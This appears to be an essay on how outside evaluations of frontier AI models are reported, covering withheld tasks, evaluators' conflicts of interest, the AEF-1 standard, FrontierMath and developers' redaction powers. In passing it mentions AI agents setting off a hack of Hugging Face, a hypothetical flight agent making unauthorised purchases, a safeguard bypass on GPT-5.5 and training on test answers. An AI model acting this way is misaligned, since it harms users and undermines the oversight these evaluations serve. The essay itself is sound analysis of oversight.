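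The second registration comes with readiness checks that outsiders can verify. The evaluator would confirm that the tasks, scoring code and metrics work as planned, and record the score it expects. Recording the expected score takes little effort and stops the evaluator from later calling any result unsurprising. The checks are practical for a test that the evaluator reuses, since it can finish them before the model arrives. They are much harder to apply to something like UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5, which the experts devised during testing. An evaluator with only four days, as SecureBio had to test Astra, could hardly build a new test and also have outsiders verify it.

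Reuel and colleagues list what the panel had to consider but don't report how it voted. Evals-Consensus, a project that includes one of their co-authors, has since published guidance on building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the project drew it up after a public consultation and a Delphi study, and individuals and organisations around the world signed a supporting statement. This is good evidence that many people in the field find the practices acceptable, but somebody would still have to test whether reports that follow them mislead fewer readers.

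### What to withhold

Evaluators keep many tasks secret because of the risks of misuse and contamination, and the same risks are reasons not to disclose everything in a report. For example, a full account of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would show readers how to repeat it. ISED points out that withholding a few tasks won't prevent contamination, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar training material. It argues that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of tasks.

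ISED's approach is to disclose different amounts to different audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more under suitable controls, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix the fault. OpenAI's public account of UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 describes how the custom harness worked but omits the bypass pattern, so readers learn how serious the weakness was but not how to exploit it.

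If the tasks are secret, ISED asks evaluators to explain how they made and checked them, and to include some invented examples if possible. It also suggests publishing part of a test and using the secret part as a control. Suppose a model scores 90% on 100 published tasks and 70% on 100 secret tasks chosen at random from the same pool. The 20-point gap is more than three times its standard error of about 5.5 points, so the model has probably trained on the published tasks or something close to them. A five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

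Selective disclosure lets an author call a detail hazardous when it is only embarrassing. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give the omitted details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from it in the report. This is a good idea, but its value depends on how specific the statement is. Readers learn much more from "The institute read all 200 tasks and found errors in the scoring of three" than from "The institute has seen the tasks." The review also takes time, and the field has only a few dozen evaluators.

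Staufer and colleagues prefer redaction as a simple way to protect sensitive material. Visible redactions let readers see where something is missing, which they can't do if the author simply leaves the passage out. Authors who withhold material should say what kind it is, why it is missing and who has seen it. Hazard and contamination are not normally reasons to hide the number of tasks, the model version, the token limit, the number of runs or the confidence interval, because these details wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or train a model to pass the test.

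## Disclosing money, staff and other ties to the developer

A report can describe every task and token limit accurately and still omit that the person who scored the runs used to work for the developer. Such a tie matters, even though it doesn't make the result wrong, because evaluators make many small judgements that outsiders can't easily check, such as which runs to disqualify for cheating and when to stop improving the harness.

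In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that is the field's main attempt to say which ties an evaluator has to disclose.

### What AEF-1 requires

The standard's full title is "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". It covers independence, access and transparency, and has a checklist near the end. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to the standard, and METR is now one of the evaluators that fill in the checklist.

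Bak-Coleman (2026) closely examines two of AEF-1's conditions in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. Under section 2.2, the developer, which AEF-1 calls the "system provider", must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A firm that the developer controls fails this condition whatever it discloses. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. Under this condition, an evaluator with a conflict is disqualified only if it hides the conflict. For example, if a rival developer owns a tenth of the firm that tests the flight agent, the firm can meet section 2.4 by disclosing that stake.

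The difficult cases are firms that a developer pays but doesn't own. If the flight agent's developer provides 70% of a firm's income, people could reasonably disagree about whether that is "financial control". Readers can only form a view if the report gives the percentage, because "We receive some funding from the developer" would be equally true at 2%.

Section 2.4 comes with specific questions that evaluators answer about themselves. One is whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. METR had to answer it for its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR interviewed Anthropic's employees and analysed about 11 weeks of internal data while the company prepared to go public.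 As Bak-Coleman points out, METR answered "No" to the question. That was correct, although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR did disclose them. Anyone who read only that answer, however, would have missed the disclosure.

METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol has a short "note on independence" that covers the confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's review of the post, but not money or former employers. METR explains its funding on a separate page of its website, which few readers of a test result will look up.

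### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman first attacked the Forum in a post on 28 November, arguing that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up the evaluators, while staff move freely between all three. People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. In a second post, on 3 December, he explained why AEF-1 didn't satisfy him.

Bak-Coleman invents an example with several conflicts of interest and says that no specific question on the checklist would catch any of them. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluator with a grant from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity. He fears that he would lose the job and any future evaluations if his report were harsh,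 so he writes a kind one.

AEF-1 also has a general condition requiring disclosure of any potential conflict "relevant to the evaluation", and the brother could not honestly claim to have met it. A standard needs a general duty like this because no list of questions can cover every family tie.

People who fill in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, and readers tend to assume those were the right questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies, credits a former OpenAI employee with work on evaluations and infrastructure. According to Bak-Coleman, the person's recent job at OpenAI doesn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. METR didn't add it under the general duty to disclose, but probably would have if the checklist had included a specific question about it.

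| Tie | What AEF-1 does about it | A question that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer controls the evaluator | Disqualifies the evaluator | Already covered |
| A rival developer owns part of the evaluator | Requires disclosure of the stake; does not expressly bar control | Does any AI developer own or control part of the evaluator? |
| A tester currently works for the developer or a rival | Asks about it | Already covered |
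| A tester used to work there, or may soon | No specific question | Has any tester worked for an AI developer in the past four years, or discussed a job with one? |
| A tester's sister owns shares in the developer | No specific question | Does any close relative of a tester have a large stake? |
| A donor owns shares in the developer | No specific question | Which donors provide more than 5% of income, and what AI holdings have they declared? |
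| The evaluator hopes the developer will invite it back | No specific question | How much of the evaluator's work depends on this developer's cooperation? |

Past and future jobs are the clearest gap in disclosure and the easiest to close. *PNAS*, a scientific journal, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant, and Bak-Coleman says every conflict policy he has read includes some such period. He also describes a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, appears as a contributor in GPT-4o's system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. People may also be reluctant to find fault with a product they worked on. The overlap was only partial, since the Transluce report was about mental health rather than persuasion, but the report did not disclose the earlier work, so readers could not judge the overlap for themselves.

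His objection about rival developers is correct on the wording, since section 2.2 mentions only control by the developer under test. His example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it.

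A rival's stake in an evaluator would be more likely to make it too harsh than too lenient. Undue harshness would mainly harm OpenAI, which chose Goodfire after the investment was public, but it could also mislead readers who assume that a damning report from an outsider must be fair. The Forum has since gone further than AEF-1, at least for embedded evaluators, by saying in its September letter that frontier AI companies should not own or govern them.

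Family ties are harder to write rules for. A question only about spouses would miss the sister in Bak-Coleman's example, and one about all relatives would require testers to ask even their cousins about their investments. METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes approvingly, has a more practical test, in which staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". A sister with a few hundred dollars in a fund that holds AI shares would pass easily, but a sister who runs the company would not. The test's weakness is that evaluators have to judge for themselves how an outsider would react.

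Objections about donors' investments apply most widely, because nearly every nonprofit evaluator has donors. METR names many of its donors and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but that rule doesn't mention investors. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of money. The fund's main backer is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR's list of donors doesn't mention this.

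There is no sign that Tallinn has tried to influence METR's findings, and he funded work on AI risk long before Anthropic existed. Bak-Coleman expects replies like this, including that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles or that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that his complaint is about the structure, and asks how people would feel if investors in BP and Shell funded those companies' evaluators through a charity.

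The comparison is partly fair, but it ignores what the donors want. A donor who funds tests because they fear AI may prefer alarming results, while one who owns shares in the developer may prefer reassuring ones. A donor like Tallinn could have both motives, and it isn't obvious which would be stronger. Disclosure is useful in either case. An evaluator may not know what its donors own, but it can ask the largest ones and report which declined to answer.

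Bak-Coleman thinks the hope of future access is the one conflict of interest that AEF-1 cannot address. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports on AI models since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and OpenAI's models appear in nine of those 12. An evaluator with a record like this would lose a large part of its work if it lost OpenAI's goodwill, even if OpenAI had never paid it.

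SecureBio is more exposed to pressure from Anthropic, which has given it the lowest of three tiers of access while SecureBio reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. There may be good reasons to begin with limited access, but SecureBio is reviewing the work of a company that will soon decide whether to expand those rights.

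Evaluators can reply that they publish unwelcome findings. In November, METR wrote that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much its AI development was accelerating. This is some evidence of independence, but it is weaker than it looks, because investors about to buy Anthropic's shares may have been pleased to hear that the company was progressing faster than it had said. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's tests for misalignment are better evidence, because it is hard to see how they would help the company.

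The flight agent's evaluator could disclose all of this in a few lines: "The developer paid us $60,000, which is 4% of our annual income, and gave us tokens worth $35,000 at list price. One of our five testers worked for the developer until last year and did not score any runs. Our largest donor has told us it owns no shares in AI companies. We have tested two earlier models for this developer and hope to test the next."

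### Whether payment changes findings

The best evidence that payment changes findings comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a different arrangement and left the rest under the old one.

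Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a friendly one. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Technicians revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had complied, and the plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

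Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the package worked, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid. An auditor who knows a technician may repeat the reading has a reason to be honest, whoever pays.

The Gujarat result applies best to commercial firms that a developer chooses and pays, and that want another contract from it. It applies less to METR, which takes no fee but still needs the developer to give it access. In Gujarat, a technician could expose a false reading by measuring the same chimney again, but rerunning an AI test with the same harness doesn't reveal that the harness makes the results look better. An equivalent check for AI would need a second evaluator to choose a harness independently.

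The evidence from medicine is broader but weaker. Bak-Coleman links to a Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, in which Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. Sponsorship was not random, so part of the difference could arise because manufacturers sponsor studies of their more promising products. Most of these researchers presumably did not commit fraud, but a sponsor can get better results without it by comparing its drug with a weak alternative.

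### FrontierMath

A well-known dispute about undisclosed funding in AI testing concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, original mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, but Epoch's contract prevented it from saying so.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with around 2% for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this support. A post on the forum LessWrong brought the matter to wider attention in January 2025.

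OpenAI's access to the answers was a more serious problem than its money. It had most of the problems and their solutions, and a company that trains a model on the solutions can get almost any score it wants. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. He conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

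Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%, well below OpenAI's December result. This gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model was not the version tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed in the meantime. Any of these differences could have lowered the score.

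After the dispute, Epoch published details of who owned the problems and who could see them, and promised to be more open with contributors. It also arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems. A model trained on the other solutions should do noticeably worse on those 50. If a model's true success rate is 25% on both sets, the difference between its scores on the 50 withheld problems and 250 others has a standard error of √(0.1875/50 + 0.1875/250), or about 6.7 percentage points. A gap of 10 points could therefore easily be chance. The withheld set is a good safeguard because it would reveal heavy training on the solutions, but it might miss light training.

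AEF-1 did not exist at the time, and its checklist might not have helped anyway, because OpenAI ran the December test itself and there was no third-party evaluator to fill it in. Anyone who reports a benchmark score should therefore say who paid for the benchmark, who owns it and which developers have seen the answers, even if the organisation that ran the test has no ties to the developer. An evaluator or benchmark maker should also refuse any contract that forbids it to name its funder, because signing one means agreeing in advance to mislead its readers.

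### Refusing payment and other remedies

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Evaluators and funders can reduce the conflict in several ways, each of which has a drawback.

METR refuses payment from developers. According to its website, it is funded by donations, with a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. This removes the most direct reason to please a developer. But METR has to understand how the newest models are trained and made safe, so it needs people who might otherwise work for the developers. Barnes says this forces METR to compete directly with them for staff. A smaller evaluator with less generous donors may be unable to compete, so a rule against all such payment could limit evaluation to the few organisations that can.

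An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can still depend on the developer. METR uses free tokens from AI companies for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that withdrew its tokens would disrupt that other work too. METR discloses that the tokens are "significant", but a dollar value for each company would be more informative. An evaluator with enough money could reduce this dependence by paying for the tokens it uses in its other work.

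According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent of the company, which means, for example, that they should not own its shares or receive its funding. These conditions are sensible, but on their own they would not exclude a firm with other commercial ties to Anthropic. Faculty, one of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools to its clients.

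A pooled fund would let developers pay for testing without paying their own evaluators. Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies contribute to an AI Assessment Fund, because philanthropy is unpredictable and too small to support enough testing. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the initial funding.

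This resembles the central fund in Gujarat, except that the plants there had no say in who audited them, so the auditors had no need to please them. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators, as Reuters notes, and the Frontier Model Forum is the developers' industry body. If its members decided which evaluators got the money, an evaluator might worry that offending one member would offend them all. A pooled fund therefore needs someone other than the developers to choose the evaluators.

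Choosing evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would be difficult because there are so few. SecureBio can't run a hacking test, and METR has no particular expertise in viruses. A government institute or an independent board could keep a short list of qualified evaluators for each subject and pick from it at random. Even a list of three would make it harder for a developer to reward a lenient evaluator with the next job.

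Cooling-off periods restrict staff who move between developers and evaluators. A four-year ban on testing a former employer would suit a large profession like accountancy, but it would do a lot of damage in AI, because the people who know best where to look for a developer's problems are often those who have just left. Such a ban would have kept Barnes, who had recently left OpenAI, off METR's evaluation of GPT-4 in March 2023.

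Restricting moves from evaluators to developers makes more sense. An evaluator could require its testers to report any job talks with a developer at once and to stop work on that developer's models while the talks last. It could also ask them not to join a developer for about six months after evaluating its models. The evaluator would lose much less expertise than under a ban on recent leavers, though hiring would become harder for an organisation that already struggles to match developers' pay.

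Recusal removes one person from a decision and lets the rest of the team continue. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panellist with a relevant tie discuss a guideline, but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. At Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, staff with a conflict over a grant they are investigating may have to disclose it to the people who approve the grant, have an independent reviewer assess the grant, or withdraw entirely. The choice depends on the conflict and, in part, on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available.

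That seems the right approach for a small field. A tester who recently left OpenAI could explain how the company's harness works and suggest where to look for faults, while colleagues without such ties decide which runs count as cheating and what the result means. But a tester in job talks with Anthropic has something to gain from the outcome, and should not work on the assessment at all if anyone else can do it. Recusing individual staff can't help when the whole organisation has the conflict, as it does when a major donor holds shares in the developer or the organisation hopes to be invited back. In that case, only another organisation could take over the work.

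## Disclosing who could edit, delay or block the report

An evaluator with no other ties to the developer may still have signed a contract that lets the developer decide what the public reads. If a report says only that the developer "reviewed" it, readers can't tell whether the developer had this power, because "reviewed" could mean anything from checking a product's name to stopping publication.

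A developer may have the right to read the draft, correct facts, redact passages, approve the text, or delay or forbid publication. Readers need to know which of these rights the developer held and which it used.

### What each power does to a result

Letting the developer read the draft before publication does little harm. The developer may notice that the evaluator confused two snapshots of the model, and if the report describes a way past the safeguards, the developer can fix the weakness before attackers read about it.

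A developer's right to correct facts can bias a score even when every correction is true, because the developer has little reason to point out mistakes in its favour. Suppose the flight agent completed 51 of 100 bookings, but in the draft the evaluator wrongly marked four of those as failures and four failed bookings as completed. The errors cancel out, so the draft's score is still 51. If the developer corrects only the four wrong failures, the score rises to 55. An evaluator that receives corrections like these should recheck all the bookings.

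Comments may also concern wording. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, covers an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, into an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI commented on the draft, METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone but stood by their findings. A change of emphasis can move a finding from the first page to an appendix without altering any facts, so an evaluator that accepts such comments should give an example or two of what it changed.

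Redaction can remove the reasons for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion intact, and it can also make the remaining evidence misleading. Suppose an evaluator finds in an airline's records that the flight agent made four purchases without approval, three for under $50 and one for $9,000. If the developer redacts the $9,000 purchase as confidential, readers will probably assume it was about as small as the other three.

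Delay matters most when people are already using the model. If the agent buys without approval in 0.5% of bookings and an airline uses it for 100,000 bookings a month, the agent will make about 1,000 unauthorised purchases while the developer delays the report for two months. By then the developer may have replaced the model, which would let it dismiss the finding as out of date.

A developer with the right to approve the text can in practice also edit, delay or block the report, because it can withhold approval until the evaluator cuts whatever the developer dislikes, or withhold it for good. How much this should worry a reader depends on how many evaluators the developer hired.

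Suppose an agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an honest evaluator gives a favourable report on 90% of safe agents and 30% of unsafe ones. If the developer hired one evaluator, a favourable report raises the chance that the agent is safe to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. The developer's right to block the report doesn't change this figure, since the developer would let a favourable report through anyway. But if the developer blocks every unfavourable report, the absence of a report lowers the chance that the agent is safe to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%.

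Now suppose the developer hired three evaluators, whose errors are independent, and allowed only one report, a favourable one, to be published. At least one of the three would report favourably on 99.9% of safe agents and about 66% of unsafe ones. A reader who knew there were three evaluators, but not what the other two found, should put the chance that the agent is safe at about 60%. If the reader learned that the other two findings were unfavourable, that chance would fall to about 6%.

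Developers and evaluators should announce a test when they agree to it, before either has seen a result, so that readers can count the tests that never led to a published report. Some reports will be missing for innocent reasons, such as a lack of time, and the evaluator should be free to explain those reasons.

A developer's power to edit, delay or block a report can influence the evaluator even if the developer never uses it, and counting the times it was used won't reveal that influence. METR and Redwood disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. An evaluator influenced by the same worry could still truthfully write that the developer asked for no changes.

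### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators. Evaluators may use their work for non-commercial research, but must first submit any publication to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't limit it to those grounds, so it could apparently refuse approval on others.

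Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them. "Unreleased" covers any version or snapshot that the public can't use on the proposed publication date, so much of what evaluators find in an early snapshot could stay confidential after the launch. If OpenAI cancelled a model because of an evaluator's findings, the evaluator would need permission to tell anyone, and the public would miss some of the cases where outside testing did the most good.

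The agreement's terms are also confidential, so an evaluator may need OpenAI's consent to quote the clause that restricts it. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that clause. Under another, looser excerpt, confidentiality lapses after two years except for trade secrets, and researchers can publish non-commercial work based on publicly available models. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so readers can't tell which terms applied to a particular test unless the evaluator tells them.

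OpenAI reviewed METR's reports on GPT-5, gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR placed its note on independence above the summary, where readers who skim will see it. METR disclosed that OpenAI could block some conclusions; without that disclosure, readers might think OpenAI could only propose edits. METR also disclosed that the review changed no conclusions, so readers have less reason to suspect cuts that OpenAI never made.

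### How the terms changed in autumn 2026

In September, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Neither phrase makes clear what a company may redact.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September accepts redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. It calls for a "time-limited" redaction process, which would stop a company from delaying a report indefinitely, but it gives no number of days and doesn't say that redactions should expire. It also calls for evaluators to have unfiltered communication with the company's board and protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

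In private, the companies were asking for much more control. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

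OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information. Yet it had required approval of METR's whole post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI may have been referring only to the new embedded evaluations, but its statement gives the impression that it had never required such approval.

A pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer had even stricter terms. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose the redactions.

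Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with access close to that of staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval. Reuters explains that evaluators in the upper two of Anthropic's three tiers can do this, while those in the lowest tier need approval.

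OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors on 16 November. Under the announced terms, they can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The blogger thezvi quotes each assessor's terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares them with the earlier terms and the Forum's proposal.

| Arrangement | Can the developer block the report? | What can it keep out? | What can the evaluator disclose about this? |
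|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | Yes, by withholding written approval | Anything, since it approves the text | Not stated; the contract terms are confidential |
| The Forum's letter, September 2026 (a proposal) | No | Material that threatens one of five listed interests | The nature of its access and the broader terms |
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Yes | Anything, since it approves the text | Not stated |
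| Anthropic, middle tier | No | Redacted passages | It can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | No | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | It can challenge redactions publicly without revealing the content |
| OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | No, but it can request a delay | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion; some of what staff say | How redactions affect its conclusions; any refusal by OpenAI to confirm what staff said |
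| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | Only for results about internal models; otherwise it can request a delay | Confidential information and results about internal models | Not stated |
| OpenAI with METR and Goodfire, November 2026 | No, but it can request a delay | Confidential information | Not stated |

The terms in Anthropic's upper two tiers are clearly better than those in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts. The terms in the lowest tier are not, and evaluators new to Anthropic are likely to start there. Anthropic understandably wants time to establish a working relationship with them, but this means a new evaluator has to write reports that Anthropic approves before it can publish one without Anthropic's approval.

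Apollo's terms with OpenAI are harder to judge. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Almost anything Apollo learns inside the company is likely to be confidential, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality when asking Apollo to redact evidence for an unfavourable finding. It is also unclear from Apollo's description what happens if Apollo refuses.

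The rule about conversations with staff also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence it may least want published. For example, if an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, and Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

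Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. That may deter employees with complaints about the company's safeguards from making contact. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

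### Reporting a conclusion when most of the evidence is missing

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic reported a conclusion that readers mostly can't check. The assessment was separate from the work of METR's embedded team and had broader terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

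METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but the redactions covered most of its best evidence. It opened the report with a summary of the redactions, which quotes Anthropic's reason for them, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and refers readers to a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR says that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing their content, but that its descriptions cover every redaction important to its conclusions.

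Even so, readers can check some findings better than others. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of a public index and include unreleased models, so outsiders can't reproduce them, though they can debate whether such an index measures the right thing.

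METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how thoroughly METR examined them. METR's word alone is some evidence, but this finding deserves less confidence than the 1.9 figure, even though it may matter more for what happens next.

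METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about what it meant, so there is little reason to assume it contains proof. Evaluators should disclose such uncertainty whenever it exists, because redaction can make weak evidence look important.

Other METR reports have much milder redaction statements. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, published the same day, METR states that it has described all the redactions important to its conclusions. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where noted. The three statements look similar at the top of a page, so a reader who has seen the mild ones may skip the serious one as boilerplate.

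An evaluator could avoid this by attaching the warning to each finding it affects. It could also state what the published evidence supports on its own. For example, it could write, "We think the acceleration will probably continue. The developer removed our main reasons. The evidence left in this report shows only that progress has been faster over the past year." Readers could then decide how far to trust the evaluator's judgement beyond the published evidence.

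### The developers' reasons for control

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

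That is a serious argument, and it applies to this subject better than to most. But McCandlish says the same information is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic would want to hide it from rivals even if publishing it were safe. Outsiders therefore can't tell which reason decided a particular redaction. The evaluator could help by stating which passages it would itself have withheld on safety grounds.

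Security is an easier reason to defend, and it should cause little conflict between the two sides because few evaluators would want to publish a working attack.

Developers also worry that evaluators' staff will take secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that measures under discussion included having company employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

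The worry that someone will take secrets to a rival is reasonable, but it is a much better reason to limit access than to limit publication. That person could pass the secrets on without a published report. Having a colleague listen in also has a drawback, because employees will be less candid about the company's faults.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing personally, argues for publishing more. Cotra says outside scientists should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence also lets readers find out which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies, so redacting a report protects a careless evaluator as well as the developer.

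Cotra wants rivals to read the details, because AI companies find it hard to share safety methods privately and mostly learn about one another's work from public documents. McCandlish wants to withhold the details from rivals. Their views conflict less than they seem to, because a method of monitoring models is worth sharing with rivals, while a method of speeding up research may not be. Details that would help with both are harder to decide on. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible, and notes that the Hugging Face report omitted the investigators' prompts and code.

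### How well the compromises work

Disclosing only the number of redactions is the easiest compromise but the least useful. Twelve redactions in a report on the flight agent could be twelve passengers' names, or eleven names and the rate of unauthorised purchases. Stating what kind of information was removed is better, if the categories are narrow. A broad category such as "commercially sensitive" could cover the rate of unauthorised purchases, because a high rate would hurt sales.

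Deciding in advance which categories of information a developer can remove, as Anthropic has done for METR's embedded team, prevents the developer from adding one after reading the findings. The categories still have to suit the report's subject. A ban on revealing anything that could speed up rivals would remove little from a report on whether a model lies to its users, but it could remove most of a report on what is speeding up AI research.

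The disclosure closest to what readers want to know is the evaluator's statement on whether the redactions mislead. It is most credible when the evaluator says they do, since that risks annoying the developer. An evaluator that hopes to work with the developer again has a reason to say they don't, so that answer is weaker evidence. Neither answer can replace the redacted evidence, because readers may be left with the right conclusion but no way to check it.

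Another organisation could read both versions and give its own view, much as McCaslin and colleagues propose for hazardous details. METR did something similar for Anthropic's own 2025 pilot risk report, reading redacted and unredacted drafts and commenting on Anthropic's redaction decisions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of the February 2026 risk report containing five passages that the public never saw, and METR tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

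Anthropic gives its upper two tiers the right to challenge a redaction publicly, which puts some pressure on the developer. Readers still can't settle the dispute, since they haven't seen the redacted passage. The Forum's proposal for direct communication with the board would at least bring the hidden evidence to people who can act on it.

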